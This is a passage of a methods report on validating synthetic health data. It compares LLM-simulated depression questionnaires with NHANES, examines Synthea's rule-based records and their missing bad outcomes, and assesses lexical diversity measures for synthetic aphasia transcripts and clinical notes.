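Keough checked simulated people both as individual cases and as a population. The audit covered 120 groups, which combine five racial categories, four gender identities (cisgender and transgender men and women), three income levels and two relationship statuses. Each prompt described one person from one group, either as a clinician's intake data or as a first-person self-description. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7 each answered every prompt 30 times, for a total of 120 × 2 × 4 × 30 = 28,800 assessments. Keough instructed the models to give statistically likely answers for the person's group in the US population.

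Keough compared the simulated patients with respondents to NHANES, a US government health survey that asks a sample of adults the same eight questions. Keough pooled the survey's results from 2005 to 2018 and weighted them to represent the adult population. To check the calculation, Keough first reproduced published figures from the same survey, including a national depression rate of 8.1%. NHANES does not record gender identity, so the comparisons below use only the 14,400 assessments of simulated cisgender patients.

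The simulated cases held up when checked individually. Keough applied the diagnostic rule on low mood and loss of interest by requiring anyone with a PHQ-8 total of 10 or more to score at least 2 on at least one of those two items. Of the 9,590 simulated people with totals that high, 257 (2.68%) broke the rule. To estimate the rate expected by chance, Keough kept each person's total fixed and redrew the eight answers at the rates at which the same model had used them for the same group. The redrawn answers broke the rule 10.4% of the time. GLM-4.7 was the exception, with 6.24% of its cases breaking the rule compared with 6.12% expected by chance. The check covers only one arithmetic rule, and Keough did not have clinicians review the cases.

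### Averages and severity bands

The simulated people scored 6.99 points on average, compared with 2.98 for real adults. The simulated scores were too high in every group that Keough could compare, by 2.8 to 5.5 points.

| Group | Real adults | Simulated | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2.91 | 7.15 | 4.24 |
| Black | 3.24 | 7.01 | 3.77 |
| Hispanic | 3.15 | 7.11 | 3.96 |
| Asian | 2.16 | 6.08 | 3.92 |
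| Low income | 4.25 | 9.73 | 5.48 |
| Middle income | 3.12 | 6.27 | 3.15 |
| High income | 2.23 | 4.98 | 2.75 |

The low-income figure somewhat overstates the models' error. The prompt also placed the person on Medicaid, the public insurance program, and real low-income adults on Medicaid average 5.52. Compared with them, the excess is 4.21, and the range of excesses across groups narrows to between 2.8 and 4.2.

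The shares in each severity band are further off than the averages.

| PHQ-8 total | Real adults | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 77.1% | 26.5% |
| 5–9 | 15.4% | 55.3% |
| 10–19 | 6.9% | 18.2% |
| 20–24 | 0.6% | 0% |

A random sample of 14,400 adults would include about 85 people with severe depression, but the simulation had none. It still had too many people with depression overall, as 18.2% reached the usual threshold of 10, compared with 7.5% of real adults. Both errors arose because the models chose the highest and lowest answers too rarely. They chose "nearly every day" for 0.9% of items and "not at all" for 33.5%, whereas real adults choose them for 3.9% and 74.8%. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini also simulated too few healthy people, and fewer than 5% of their simulated people scored 4 or less.

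A reviewer needs a fairly large sample to notice that severe cases are missing. If 0.6% of people are severe cases, a generator that matches the population perfectly will produce none in 100 records about 55% of the time (0.994¹⁰⁰). With 500 records, that falls to about 5%.

In *The Average Patient*, language models produced high totals when the prompt named severe depression. The missing tail in Keough's data is therefore probably due in large part to prompts that specified only demographics. A developer can decide how many patients to simulate at each severity level and name the level in each prompt. The totals still need checking, because a one-line description put only 39% of them in the requested band. Asking for a specific total instead raised this to 68%, and adding five real answer sheets from the band raised it to 83%.

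### Differences between groups

Keough paired simulated groups that differed only in race. In NHANES, Black adults score 0.33 points above White adults, but in the simulation they scored 0.13 below, a difference that could be due to chance. Hispanic adults score 0.24 above White adults in the survey but scored 0.03 below them in the simulation. Asian adults score 0.76 below White adults in the survey and scored 1.07 below them in the simulation. The gap between low and high incomes more than doubled, from 2.02 points in the survey to 4.75 in the simulation.

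The racial gaps differ by model, which the pooled figures don't show. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini put Black adults about 0.2 points above White adults, while Gemini-3-Flash and GLM-4.7 put them 0.4 and 0.6 points below. These differences are small on a 24-point scale, and the inflated income gap would distort most uses of the data more. But someone auditing a screening tool for racial disparities on this population might find none and wrongly clear the tool, because the generator had already removed the disparity.

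### Symptoms that occur together

Two populations can have identical totals and differ in which symptoms go together. Keough computed the correlation between every pair of PHQ-8 items within each group, and then the distance between two groups' tables of correlations:

d = √ Σ (rᵢⱼ − r′ᵢⱼ)²

Here rᵢⱼ is the correlation between items *i* and *j* in one group, and r′ᵢⱼ is the same correlation in the other. Because correlations can change with severity, Keough matched the groups on severity first and repeated the calculation with shuffled group labels. The distance between low-income and high-income people was 0.80, while 95% of the shuffles gave 0.19 or less. The distance between Black and White people was 0.21, against 0.14 for the shuffles. The models seem to have given poor people a different pattern of depression than rich people, not just a higher score.

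To compare the simulated groups with real adults, Keough fitted a model in which a single underlying trait, depression, explains all the correlations, and measured how far the fitted correlations were from the observed ones. The average gap (the standardized root mean square residual) was 0.042 for NHANES and 0.093 to 0.125 for the simulated groups. *The Average Patient* compares the correlations that remain when the total is held fixed. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern as NHANES, real samples scored 0.53 to 0.77 and the 17 models scored 0.13 to 0.61.

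Keough cites a 2026 study by Villarreal-Zegarra and Bellido-Boza, who fitted similar models to synthetic PHQ-8, PHQ-9 and anxiety questionnaires and reported good fit. Keough's own data partly supports their finding. Nine of twelve groups had a gap below the usual limit of 0.08 in both Gemini-3-Flash and GLM-4.7, but these counts fell to six and four, respectively, with a method better suited to four-option answers. No group met the limit in the other two language models. Good fit is also a weak test, since it means that one trait can account for the synthetic correlations, which may still be much stronger or weaker than real ones.

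*Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) has more encouraging results, though for personality rather than depression. Its method adds a small trained component to a language model and feeds it trait scores that vary together as they do in real people. On questions the model had not trained on, the synthetic answers matched the human five-factor structure at about 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. The method needs real people's scores, so it would help only a developer who already has questionnaire data and wants more.

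### Repeating the same prompt

Two runs of the same model on the same prompt placed the simulated person in different severity bands 35.4% of the time for the clinician's version and 32.2% of the time for the first-person version. More than half of these changes crossed the cutoff of 10, where a clinician would start to consider treatment, so in about one in five pairs of runs the person fell on opposite sides of that cutoff.

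Some variation in bands between runs is necessary if each run is meant to represent a new person from the group. Two adults picked at random from NHANES would also fall in different bands about 38% of the time, based on the shares above. But if a developer runs the prompt once and stores the answer as a fact about one patient, a third of such answers would change on a second run.

In a follow-up on twelve groups, setting the temperature, which controls random variation in a model's output, to 0 cut band changes from 37.3% to 1.6% for GPT-4o-mini, mostly by making the model repeat itself. In 58% of that model's groups, all 30 runs gave the same total. GLM-4.7 hardly changed, going from 41.4% to 37.8%. When a prompt had produced totals on both sides of 10, a temperature of 0 usually gave totals on only one side, which hid the uncertainty. A developer who needs one answer per patient is better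 off running the prompt several times and taking the most common band. For this answer to match the model's own most common band 90% of the time, DeepSeek-V3 needed five runs and Gemini-3-Flash needed seven, while the other two models did not reach 90% in fifteen runs.

### Why subtracting a constant does not work

Subtracting 4.01 from every simulated total would make the overall average match the real one. It would also make totals below 4 negative and leave nobody above 15, since no cisgender person scored 20 or more. Low-income adults would average 5.72 compared with a real 4.25, and high-income adults 0.97 compared with a real 2.23. The racial gaps would remain because every group's average would fall by the same amount.

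Subtracting a separate constant for each group would correct those averages but not the shape of the distribution. In DeepSeek-V3's data, 87% of totals lie between 5 and 9, and subtracting a constant moves that cluster down the scale without spreading it out. People also belong to several groups at once. When Keough added up the separate effects of race, gender, income and relationship status, the sums differed from the actual averages of the combined groups by up to about 0.4 points in either direction. That error is small compared with the random variation between runs, and on its own it would be a weak reason to abandon correction.

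The correlations are a stronger reason not to correct the scores with constants. Adding a constant to a variable does not change its correlation with other variables, so this correction cannot restore the correlations between symptoms found in real patients. A correction fitted to one model would also not suit another, since the average excess ranged from 2.7 points for GLM-4.7 to 4.9 for GPT-4o-mini.

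A developer could also replace each simulated total with the real total of the same rank, so that the totals match NHANES by construction. But no simulated total is above 19, so the simulated patients with the highest totals would be labeled "severe" even though their answers describe milder symptoms, which is again a lost severity gradient.

### How much of the excess is error

Real people's scores depend on who asks them and where, so the size of the excess is less certain than the shape. Until 2020, NHANES interviewers asked the depression questions in person, and people report fewer symptoms to an interviewer than on a form. The 2021–2023 survey switched to self-interviewing by computer, and the adult average rose to 3.97, partly because of the switch and partly because depression had become more common. Compared with these newer figures, every excess is about a point smaller, but the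 smallest is still 1.8 points.

The prompts also describe a setting closer to a screening visit than a household survey. Keough estimates that primary care patients average between 4.6 and 5.6, which would make the simulated average 1.4 to 2.4 points too high, but had to reconstruct that range from subgroup figures. An online panel averaged 6.38, only 0.6 below the simulation. A different comparison group could therefore explain much of the four-point excess. It could not explain the missing severe cases, because severe depression is more common among clinic patients than in household surveys.

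Simulated patients can also under-report symptoms. In *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses*, O'Malley found that OpenAI models did this when the prompt made clear what was being assessed, with average depression and anxiety scores falling by up to 11.9 points. Developers therefore can't assume that simulated patients will be too ill, and should measure the error again after changing the model or the wording of the prompt.

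Keough's design does not show how much simulated people differ from one another, because each group's thirty answers came from a single description. *The Average Patient* partly addresses this question. Among simulated patients with PHQ-9 totals from 15 to 24, at least 99% had all of the first eight symptoms, compared with 47–62% of real respondents with the same totals. When the researchers gave a model a real person's answers to put into words in an interview, they recovered half to two thirds of the variation in those answers.

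Keough chose four cheap models because a high-volume project would probably use them, and the findings apply to that price tier as it stood in early 2026. More expensive models may not produce more variety. In *The Average Patient*, larger models did not reliably vary more than smaller ones from the same family, and none of 52 configurations exceeded 57% of the variety among real people. Nobody has repeated Keough's comparison of averages and bands on stronger models.

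### Synthea, a population built from rules

Synthea generates whole patient records from rules, and its errors are of a different kind. According to MITRE's *Synthea Synthetic Data Overview*, the program uses US census data to create individuals who match a region's population, then simulates each one from birth until death or the present day. Each disease has a module, a flow chart of states that the person moves through. Some states control timing, such as a delay before a risk begins, and others add an entry to the record, such as the onset of a condition or a procedure. Fixed probabilities decide which branch the person follows. In a module for ear infections, for instance, a child's chance of infection depends on age, and an infection leads to a visit and then either an antibiotic or a painkiller. The probabilities come from published statistics and care guidelines, not from individual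 patients' records.

In *The validity of synthetic clinical data* (2019), Chen, Chun and colleagues tested a Synthea population of 1,193,439 Massachusetts residents using clinical quality measures, the published rates US health programs use to judge hospitals and insurers.

| Measure | Synthea | Massachusetts | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had colorectal cancer screening | 68.7% | 77.3% | 69.8% |
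| Died within 30 days of admission for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) | 0.7% (3 of 409) | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| Had complications after hip or knee replacement | 0% (0 of 207) | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| Had high blood pressure under control | 0% (0 of 241,311) | 74.5% | 69.7% |

The 63% for cancer screening in the paper's abstract differs from the figure elsewhere in the paper, and the death rate under a broader definition of a COPD admission is 5.7% in one place and 4.7% in another. Neither inconsistency changes the finding that Synthea did well on whether patients received a service and badly on what happened to them afterwards.

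Chance does not explain the absence of surgical complications. At the real rate, 207 operations would all be free of complications only about 0.2% of the time. Synthea's modules used a code for only one of the eight complications in the measure, pneumonia, so most of them could not occur. Li (2019), in *Issues With Synthea Generated Patient Data for Use in Clinical Quality Measure*, traced the blood pressure result to the module that diagnoses hypertension. After the diagnosis, the module generated only readings of 140/90 or higher, and medication did not lower them.

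Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to modules that follow clinical guidelines, which describe care as it should be and so leave out the lapses that quality measures are meant to detect. Missed appointments and infected wounds appear in the data only if someone writes them into the rules. The share of adults with high blood pressure was still close to the real figure (30.9% against 33.4%), and a single record of a man whose blood pressure stays high despite treatment looks ordinary. The fault is visible only across all 241,311 such patients, none of whom improved.

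This result comes from an older version of Synthea. Chen's team tested a version with 38 disease modules, while Brown University's *SyntheticRI 2026* (2026), a set of simulated Rhode Island residents, draws on more than 80. Synthea's *Releases* lists an updated hypertension module and a new sepsis module in version 2.7.0, and a rewritten metabolic syndrome module, which Li had criticized, in version 3.1.0. The changes are in the right areas, but the release notes include no outcome rates, so users interested in blood pressure control or surgical complications still have to calculate them.

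Wagner and Blacketer (2024), in *Evaluating Synthea*, tested version 2.7 on 1.16 million simulated Californians, but for how common diseases were and not for how treatment turned out. They used the standardized mean difference, which divides the gap between two groups by the typical spread within them. For two shares *p* and *q* it is

(p − q) / √[(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / 2]

A value below 0.08 counted as a very close match and one above 0.30 as a poor match. Coronary heart disease scored 0.04 and hypertension 0.09, while the share of White residents (0.34) and the oldest age group (1.17) were poor matches.

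The measure is convenient for comparing many variables at once, but it detects missing rare cases poorly. If severe depression affects 0.6% of adults and a synthetic population has no cases, the formula gives 0.11. That counts as moderate similarity on Wagner and Blacketer's scale and barely exceeds the limit of 0.1 that *A method for generating synthetic longitudinal health data* describes as often recommended. A reviewer should count the severe cases directly.

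Errors in Synthea are easier to fix than errors in a language model, because someone can find the rule and rewrite it. Writing rules takes time, though, and MITRE warns that the level of detail varies between modules and that rarer conditions may have no module. *Automatic Extraction of Rules for Generating Synthetic Patient Data* (2025) derives the rules for glioblastoma, a brain cancer, from real population data. *Leveraging Generative AI to Enhance Synthea Module Development* (2025) proposes having language models help write modules, but probabilities produced this way need to be compared with real statistics, like any other output of a language model. *Innovative digital twin framework for early risk detection and personalized perinatal healthcare* used 500 simulated women from Synthea to test whether its software could process the records, and states that this cannot replace validation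 with real patients.

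## Measuring lexical diversity

A reviewer can compare simulated questionnaire totals with a national survey, but a transcript has no total. Developers often report its lexical diversity instead, which is the range of words the speaker uses, because a computer can calculate it in seconds. The simplest formula is misleading when texts differ in length, as transcripts of patients' speech nearly always do. Even a correct figure needs to be compared with a real patient's, because a high score may mean that the text sounds too healthy.

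### Why the type-token ratio falls as a text grows

The type-token ratio (TTR) is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The cat is in the tree" has six words, five of them different, so its TTR is 5/6, or 0.83.

The ratio falls as the speaker goes on. "Cat" counts as a different word only the first time, and every later mention adds to the total alone. To a good approximation, the number of different words follows a rule known as Heaps' law:

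V = k × Nᵇ

Here V is the number of different words, N is the total number of words, and *k* and *b* are constants, with *b* below 1. Dividing both sides by N gives the ratio:

TTR = V / N = k × Nᵇ⁻¹

Since *b* − 1 is negative, the ratio falls as N grows. With *b* = 0.7, doubling the length of a text multiplies its TTR by about 0.81 (2^−0.3), even if the speaker's vocabulary is the same.

The twelve real Cat Rescue transcripts that Pittman and colleagues used as their reference show the effect. The healthy speakers averaged 221 words with a TTR of 0.52, and the speakers with aphasia averaged 76 words with a TTR of 0.56. The impaired group therefore looks more diverse by TTR, although its members used only about 43 different words each, compared with about 115 for the healthy speakers.

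To compare the groups at the same length, assume that *b* is 0.7. The healthy speakers, cut to 76 words, would then score

0.52 × (221 / 76)^0.3 ≈ 0.72

which puts them well ahead of the speakers with aphasia. The value of *b* is an assumption, but the study's own figures allow a rough check. Random samples of 50 words from the healthy speakers contained 37.5 different words, a ratio of 0.75. A fall from 0.75 at 50 words to 0.52 at 221 implies a *b* of about 0.75, and the adjusted score becomes 0.68. The healthy speakers come out ahead for any *b* below 0.93.

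Wright, Silverman and Newhoff (2003), in *Measures of lexical diversity in aphasia*, warned that both the type-token ratio (TTR) and a plain count of different words need samples of equal length. Researchers still use simple ratios for synthetic patients. Warner, LeDue and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic patient and interview transcript creator*, report a distinct-word ratio of 0.44 for a simulated psychiatric patient and describe it as similar to the average of 0.50 for 10,000 episodes of radio dialogue. Without matched lengths, the comparison reveals little about vocabulary. Radio guests are also the wrong reference for psychiatric patients.

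### What length does not explain

The same law can separate the effect of length from the rest of the change in Pittman's synthetic transcripts. The expected TTR in the table below starts from each generator's TTR at the mild level and changes only the length, with *b* = 0.7. Lexical density is the share of content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) rather than function words such as "the" and "and".

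| Source | Words | TTR | TTR expected from length | Different words | Lexical density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy speakers | 220.8 | 0.52 | | 37.5 | 0.58 |
| Speakers with aphasia | 76.4 | 0.56 | | 29.3 | 0.54 |
| Rules, mild | 36.5 | 0.62 | | 22.7 | 0.52 |
| Rules, very severe | 30.0 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 19.5 | 0.55 |
| Mistral, mild | 109.8 | 0.67 | | 38.0 | 0.52 |
| Mistral, moderate | 123.4 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 39.4 | 0.48 |
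| Mistral, severe | 90.4 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 38.6 | 0.56 |
| Mistral, very severe | 35.4 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 27.5 | 0.55 |
| Llama, mild | 156.8 | 0.61 | | 38.5 | 0.49 |
| Llama, moderate | 144.5 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 43.7 | 0.52 |
| Llama, severe | 116.8 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 44.9 | 0.58 |
| Llama, very severe | 99.3 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 47.9 | 0.74 |

Shorter transcripts would explain the rule-based generator's small rise in TTR. Llama's ratio rises at every severity level and ends at 0.94, far above the 0.70 that length accounts for. In a 99-word transcript, a ratio of 0.94 means that only about six words are repeats. By the same length calculation, the real speakers with aphasia would score about 0.52 at 99 words, and the healthy speakers about 0.66.

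One of the Llama transcripts that Pittman's team printed is an extreme case. Without its stage directions, it has 68 words, and the only repeated word is "like", which occurs twice. The speaker uses "cats", "cat", "kitty", "kitten" and "feline", then lists things associated with pets, including whiskers, food, a blanket and purring.

The sampling settings did not penalize repetition, so the low repetition most likely comes from the clipped style specified in the severe and very severe prompts. Function words account for many of the repeated words in ordinary English, so a speaker who drops them repeats few words. Llama's lexical density fits this explanation, since it rises from 0.49 to 0.74 across the four severity levels. Its average of 0.58 is close to the 0.54 of real speakers with aphasia, but the average hides this rise.

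In Mistral's transcripts, by contrast, the TTR at the very severe level is 0.77, well below the 0.94 predicted from their length (0.84 if *b* is 0.8). These transcripts repeat more words for their length than the mild ones do, even though their raw TTR is higher. This is at best an indication, because there are only eight transcripts per level and the law is rough for very short texts.

### A change of measure at 50 words

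The count of different words can still depend on transcript length. Pittman's team standardized it to 50 words, but according to a footnote, they counted all the different words in shorter transcripts.

Mistral's figures are 38.0, 39.4 and 38.6 at the first three levels and 27.5 at the last, very severe. The very severe transcripts average only 35.4 words, so most or all of them must have received the plain count of different words, which cannot exceed the transcript's length however rich the speaker's vocabulary. Dividing 27.5 by 35.4 supports this, since it gives 0.78, almost exactly the TTR for that level. Pittman's team nevertheless counts the fall among the realistic changes that make Mistral its best generator.

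The paper does not discuss this effect, so its size has to be inferred from the footnote and the averages. Scaling the 38.6 different words at the severe level from 50 words down to 35, with *b* = 0.7, gives about 30. By that estimate, the real fall is about 3 words, and the change of measure accounts for the other 8. Mistral's most impaired speakers say much less, but there is little sign that their vocabulary is poorer relative to the amount they say.

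Bestgen found in *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts* that counts based on random samples still depend on text length if the program puts each word back before drawing the next, because it then draws the same word several times from a short text. Pittman's program cannot have worked this way, because even a 99-word text with no repeated words would have averaged only about 39 different words per sample, and Llama's very severe transcripts averaged 47.9.

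### Measures that correct for length

**The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR)** is the average TTR over windows of a fixed size. The first window covers the first *w* words, and each later window starts one word further along, until the end of the text.

Cunningham and Haley, in *Measuring Lexical Diversity for Discourse Analysis in Aphasia*, describe a person with severe aphasia (Aphasia Quotient 28) whose whole retelling of Cinderella was "a birch much I try pretty I don't know". With a window of five words, the nine words give five windows. Two of these contain "I" twice and score 0.8, and the other three score 1. The MATTR is their average, 4.6 / 5 = 0.92.

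**The measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD)** is the average number of words a speaker produces before the TTR drops below a set value, normally 0.72. The program recalculates the ratio word by word from the start of the transcript. Each time the ratio drops below 0.72, the program counts a completed stretch and starts again from the next word. Any words left at the end count as a fraction of a stretch. For example, if their ratio has fallen from 1 to 0.86, halfway to 0.72, they count as half. A 100-word transcript with two full stretches and such a remainder would score 100 / 2.5 = 40. The program then repeats the process from the last word backwards and averages the two scores. *MTLD, vocd-D, and HD-D* (2010), the validation study for MTLD, compared it with the main alternatives.

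**HD-D** is the TTR to expect, on average, in a random sample of the text, usually 42 words, drawn without putting any back. If a word occurs *f* times in a text of N words, the probability that the sample includes it at least once is

1 − C(N − f, 42) / C(N, 42)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. Adding up these probabilities for all the different words gives the expected number of different words, and dividing by 42 gives HD-D. In a 100-word transcript, a word that occurs once has a probability of 0.42, and "cat" said five times has a probability of 0.94. A speaker who said "cat", "kitten", "kitty", "feline" and "pet" once each would add 2.10 to the sum instead of 0.94.

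An older program, vocd-D, estimates much the same quantity. It draws random samples of 35 to 50 words, plots how the TTR falls as the samples get larger, and fits a curve. It needs a text of at least 50 words.

These measures are sensitive to different kinds of repetition. MATTR with a short window detects a word that the speaker repeats in quick succession but not one repeated a minute later, whereas HD-D ignores word order. All three measures count "kitten" and "feline" as different words even when they refer to the same animal, so a generator scores higher if it keeps changing its word for the cat.

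### How the measures perform on aphasic speech

Fergadiotis, Wright and West, in *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Narrative Discourse of People With Aphasia*, applied these measures to Cinderella stories by 101 people. They estimated that a common factor, which they took to be lexical diversity itself, accounted for 93% of the variation in MTLD scores, 79% in vocd-D and about 72% in MATTR with a 17-word window. Part of the remaining variation in vocd-D was negatively correlated with plain TTR, which suggests that vocd-D scores rise as texts get longer. They found no such length effect for MTLD or MATTR. The later *Psychometric Evaluation of Lexical Diversity Indices* (Fergadiotis, Wright and Green, 2015) again found MATTR and MTLD stronger than the other two measures it tested.

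The 50-word minimum distorted the results more. About 27% of the 101 people said too little to receive a vocd-D score, and their speech was also less varied. The average was 31.6 among those with a score, but 28.2 once the researchers had estimated the missing values from HD-D. When synthetic data are checked against real data, leaving out people who say little would have the largest effect at the most severe level, where speakers say least. It would raise the real average there and flatten the real gradient, so a generator whose gradient is too flat would seem to match.

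Cunningham and Haley's study is the more useful one for severity. It covers 478 speakers, 225 of them with aphasia, and compares MATTR with word entropy, which they call the word information measure:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is word *i*'s share of the transcript. Entropy is high when a speaker uses many words about equally often and low when a few words dominate. Unlike MATTR, it increases with transcript length.

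| Severity | MATTR (window of 5) | Word entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.91 | 3.90 |
| Moderate | 0.89 | 3.56 |
| Severe | 0.89 | 3.49 |
| Very severe | 0.84 | 2.40 |

MATTR did not differ significantly between any two severity levels after correction for multiple comparisons. Entropy differed significantly between all levels except moderate and severe. MATTR was better at distinguishing people with aphasia from healthy speakers. Given one randomly chosen person from each group, MATTR would put them in the right order 94% of the time, compared with 88% for entropy.

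The nine-word Cinderella retelling shows how MATTR can miss severity. Its score of 0.92 is above the average of 0.90 for people with aphasia, although the speaker conveyed almost nothing of the story. The same speaker's entropy is near the bottom of the group, but largely because they said so little. Word count and diagnosis together explained 89% of the variation in entropy, so when word count and entropy both fall with severity, the entropy result adds little to the word count result.

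The paper labels these entropy figures as bits, but they are in nats (natural logarithms). It reports 2.04 bits for the nine-word transcript, while its base-2 formula gives 2.95. The paper's other worked example has the same discrepancy. A reviewer who used these figures as a reference and calculated entropy in bits for synthetic transcripts would get values 44% higher on the same text, and might wrongly conclude that the generator had inflated its vocabulary.

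Researchers disagree about how reliable HD-D is. *Evaluating evidence for the reliability and validity of lexical diversity indices*, a study of second-language speech, lists it and vocd-D among measures that have repeatedly proved unreliable in learners' writing. Bestgen compared ten measures and found that text length affected HD-D the least, with MATTR slightly ahead of MTLD among the rest. He attributes part of the disagreement to earlier studies, which cut a text into shorter pieces and checked whether the score stayed the same. A word that occurs once at the start and once at the end counts as a repeat in the whole text but not in the pieces, so HD-D should change, but the test treats the change as a fault.

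Bestgen's argument is convincing, but his main data were essays cut to 240 or 400 words, and the shortest samples he took from them had 60 words. Many people with aphasia say fewer than that in a sample. When aphasia is severe, the choice of measure depends less on which is best in general than on which can be calculated from so few words.

Bestgen also found that, with every measure, changing the window or sample size changes the ranking of texts, so one essay can be more diverse than another at 50 words and less diverse at 200. *Measurement of Lexical Diversity in Children's Spoken Language* mentions published windows from 17 words for patients with aphasia to 100 for children, and scores from different windows are not comparable.

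### Why more varied wording can be less valid

A wider vocabulary often goes with better writing in student essays, but in clinical speech, repetition may be a symptom. According to Cunningham and Haley, people with aphasia may repeat words because they can't find the next one, have trouble producing the sounds, or fall back on the same simple sentence pattern. Hoang and colleagues cite research reporting that depressed patients also often repeat words and ideas.

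Language models tend to score higher than people on lexical diversity. In *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025), 120 model-written texts scored 43.0 on MATTR and 240 human texts scored 38.5. The model texts were longer (466 words against 273), which would have lowered a plain TTR. A separate score for words repeated close together was 6.9 for the models and 16.4 for the people. *SlopBench* (2026) compared language models with collections of human writing and found a higher MTLD for the models in all 72 pairings of model and domain. Some of that gap may come from very short human messages. The fairest comparison was on emails of similar length, where the human average was 101.5 and the models ranged from 107.3 to 149.8.

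The same pattern holds for simulated patients with depression. When Hoang's team calculated the MTLD of everything each patient said in a conversation, almost all the simulated patients scored higher than the typical human patient, and their scores varied less. Mental health professionals who read the conversations criticized the less realistic ones for sophisticated vocabulary and missing hesitations.

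But the same model can inflate diversity by different amounts on different tasks. Llama 3.1 8B, which produced the ratio of 0.94 in Pittman's study, was among the closest to human diversity in Hoang's, and the much larger gpt-oss-120b was the furthest from it. The aphasia prompts asked for broken phrases, while the depression prompts asked for conversation. Developers therefore have to measure diversity again for each new prompt, even with a model they have already tested.

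Diversity also depends on the sampling temperature. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) found that MATTR at a temperature of 1 was at least as high as at 0 in every case but one. A few models, including some from Anthropic, had MATTR close to that of human texts at both temperatures. A developer could therefore lower the temperature until the average MATTR matched that of real patients. The transcripts would then repeat words as often as patients do, but not necessarily the same words or in the places where patients get stuck.

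Real aphasic speech does not always become less varied as severity rises. People with agrammatism, a loss of grammar, leave out function words, and Cunningham and Haley point out that this removes many normal repeats and can keep MATTR fairly high. Some of the rise in Llama's TTR could therefore be realistic, but the full rise is too large, since even the healthy speakers in Pittman's reference have a much lower TTR.

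Measured lexical diversity depends heavily on whether fillers and repetitions are counted. The invented line "the cat the cat um the cat is up um up the tree" has 13 words, six of them different, so its TTR is 0.46. Removing the fillers and repetitions leaves "the cat is up the tree", which has a TTR of 0.83. Fergadiotis's team removed them, along with function words and speech errors, while Cunningham and Haley kept them. Removing them makes sense for estimating how many words a patient can still retrieve, but it also deletes much of what distinguishes a real transcript from a fluent synthetic one.

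Fillers can inflate diversity as well as lower it. In the sample transcripts from Pittman's rule-based generator, the inserted words include "um", "uh", "uh-huh", "um-hum", "ah", "oh", "yup" and "nope". Each counts as a different word the first time it appears, so a real speaker who says "um" five times adds only one distinct word, while a few different fillers visibly raise the diversity of a 35-word transcript.

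### Clinical notes with more words and looser phrases

*Privacy-, linguistic-, and information-preserving synthesis of clinical documentation through generative agents* (van Velzen, van der Willigen and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 synthetic records with 13 real ones from Dutch patients with low back pain at a physiotherapy clinic. Word entropy was 9.98 bits across all the synthetic records and 9.35 bits across the real ones. The difference of 0.63 bits means that the synthetic vocabulary was in effect about 1.5 times as large (2^0.63). The two sets had similar total lengths, so length explains little of the difference. Individually, every synthetic record also had higher entropy than every real one.

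The team also measured how strongly neighbouring words belong together, using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is how often the two words occur side by side, and p(x) and p(y) are how often each occurs. A fixed phrase such as "low back" scores high because its words appear together far more often than they would by chance. Average PMI was 5.98 for the synthetic records and 6.92 for the real ones, so the synthetic text had fewer fixed phrases, despite its larger vocabulary. Clinicians repeat the same phrases many times a day, and a model that rephrases them loses a regularity that software for reading notes relies on.

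The evidence for looser phrases is weaker than the evidence for entropy. When PMI was calculated within each record, it averaged 6.26 against 6.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The real records also contained duplicated passages and frequent abbreviations, which the synthetic ones lacked, so some of the gap may reflect clinicians copying and pasting. A generator may need to imitate this duplication if its records will train software to read real notes, but not if they will teach students to write notes.

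Van Velzen's team says the entropy of synthetic notes should be similar to that of real notes, and treats much higher entropy as a sign of random or incoherent wording. That is the right standard, but the paper also describes the synthetic notes as surpassing the real ones in word diversity, as if more were better.

### Choosing a measure

The length of the shortest real transcripts limits the choice, because a measure that rejects them removes the most severe patients from the comparison.

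| Measure | Shortest usable text | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| TTR or raw count of different words | Any, if all texts are equally long | Changes with length |
| MATTR | The window size, at least 5 words | Barely separates severity levels at a window of 5 |
| MTLD | About 20 words | The leftover stretch distorts scores for short or very varied texts |
| HD-D | 42 words with the usual setting | Ignores word order; disputed for learners' language |
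| vocd-D | 50 words | Drops the least talkative speakers |
| Word entropy | Any | Mostly reflects how much the person said |

For picture descriptions by people with aphasia, a sensible plan is to report word count separately and use MATTR as the main measure of diversity. The window should be short enough to include nearly all speakers with severe aphasia, perhaps ten words, and the reviewer should choose it before looking at the synthetic text. Repeating the analysis with a second window, say 25 words, shows whether the conclusion depends on window length. MTLD is worth adding for the longer transcripts. For clinical notes, which run to hundreds of words, Bestgen's defaults of 42 for HD-D and 50 for MATTR are more suitable and make the results easier to compare with other studies.

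The real and synthetic texts must be prepared identically. Language models insert stage directions such as "pauses" between asterisks, which a program will count as words unless someone removes them. The main count should include fillers and repeated words, and a second count should leave them out. If the synthetic text matches the real text only in the second count, the generator has reproduced the patients' vocabulary but not their difficulty in using it.

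The reviewer should compare real and synthetic transcripts separately at each severity level, looking at the spread as well as the average. Each figure should be accompanied by the number of real and synthetic transcripts that were too short to score. At the severe level, a synthetic average higher than the real one is a fault to investigate, just as a lower one would be.

All of these measures work within a single text. A thousand transcripts could each have a realistic MATTR and still tell the story in the same order, with the same opening. In *SlopBench*, Mistral Large ranked in the middle of the models for lexical diversity but scored 91.2 for repeated openings. Finding that kind of repetition requires comparing the texts with one another.

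## Detecting mode collapse in a generated corpus

Repeated openings are one sign of mode collapse, in which a generator's outputs cluster into a few typical forms. Scoring outputs one at a time misses it because, as *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out, the collapsed outputs are good by whatever standard is used to score them.

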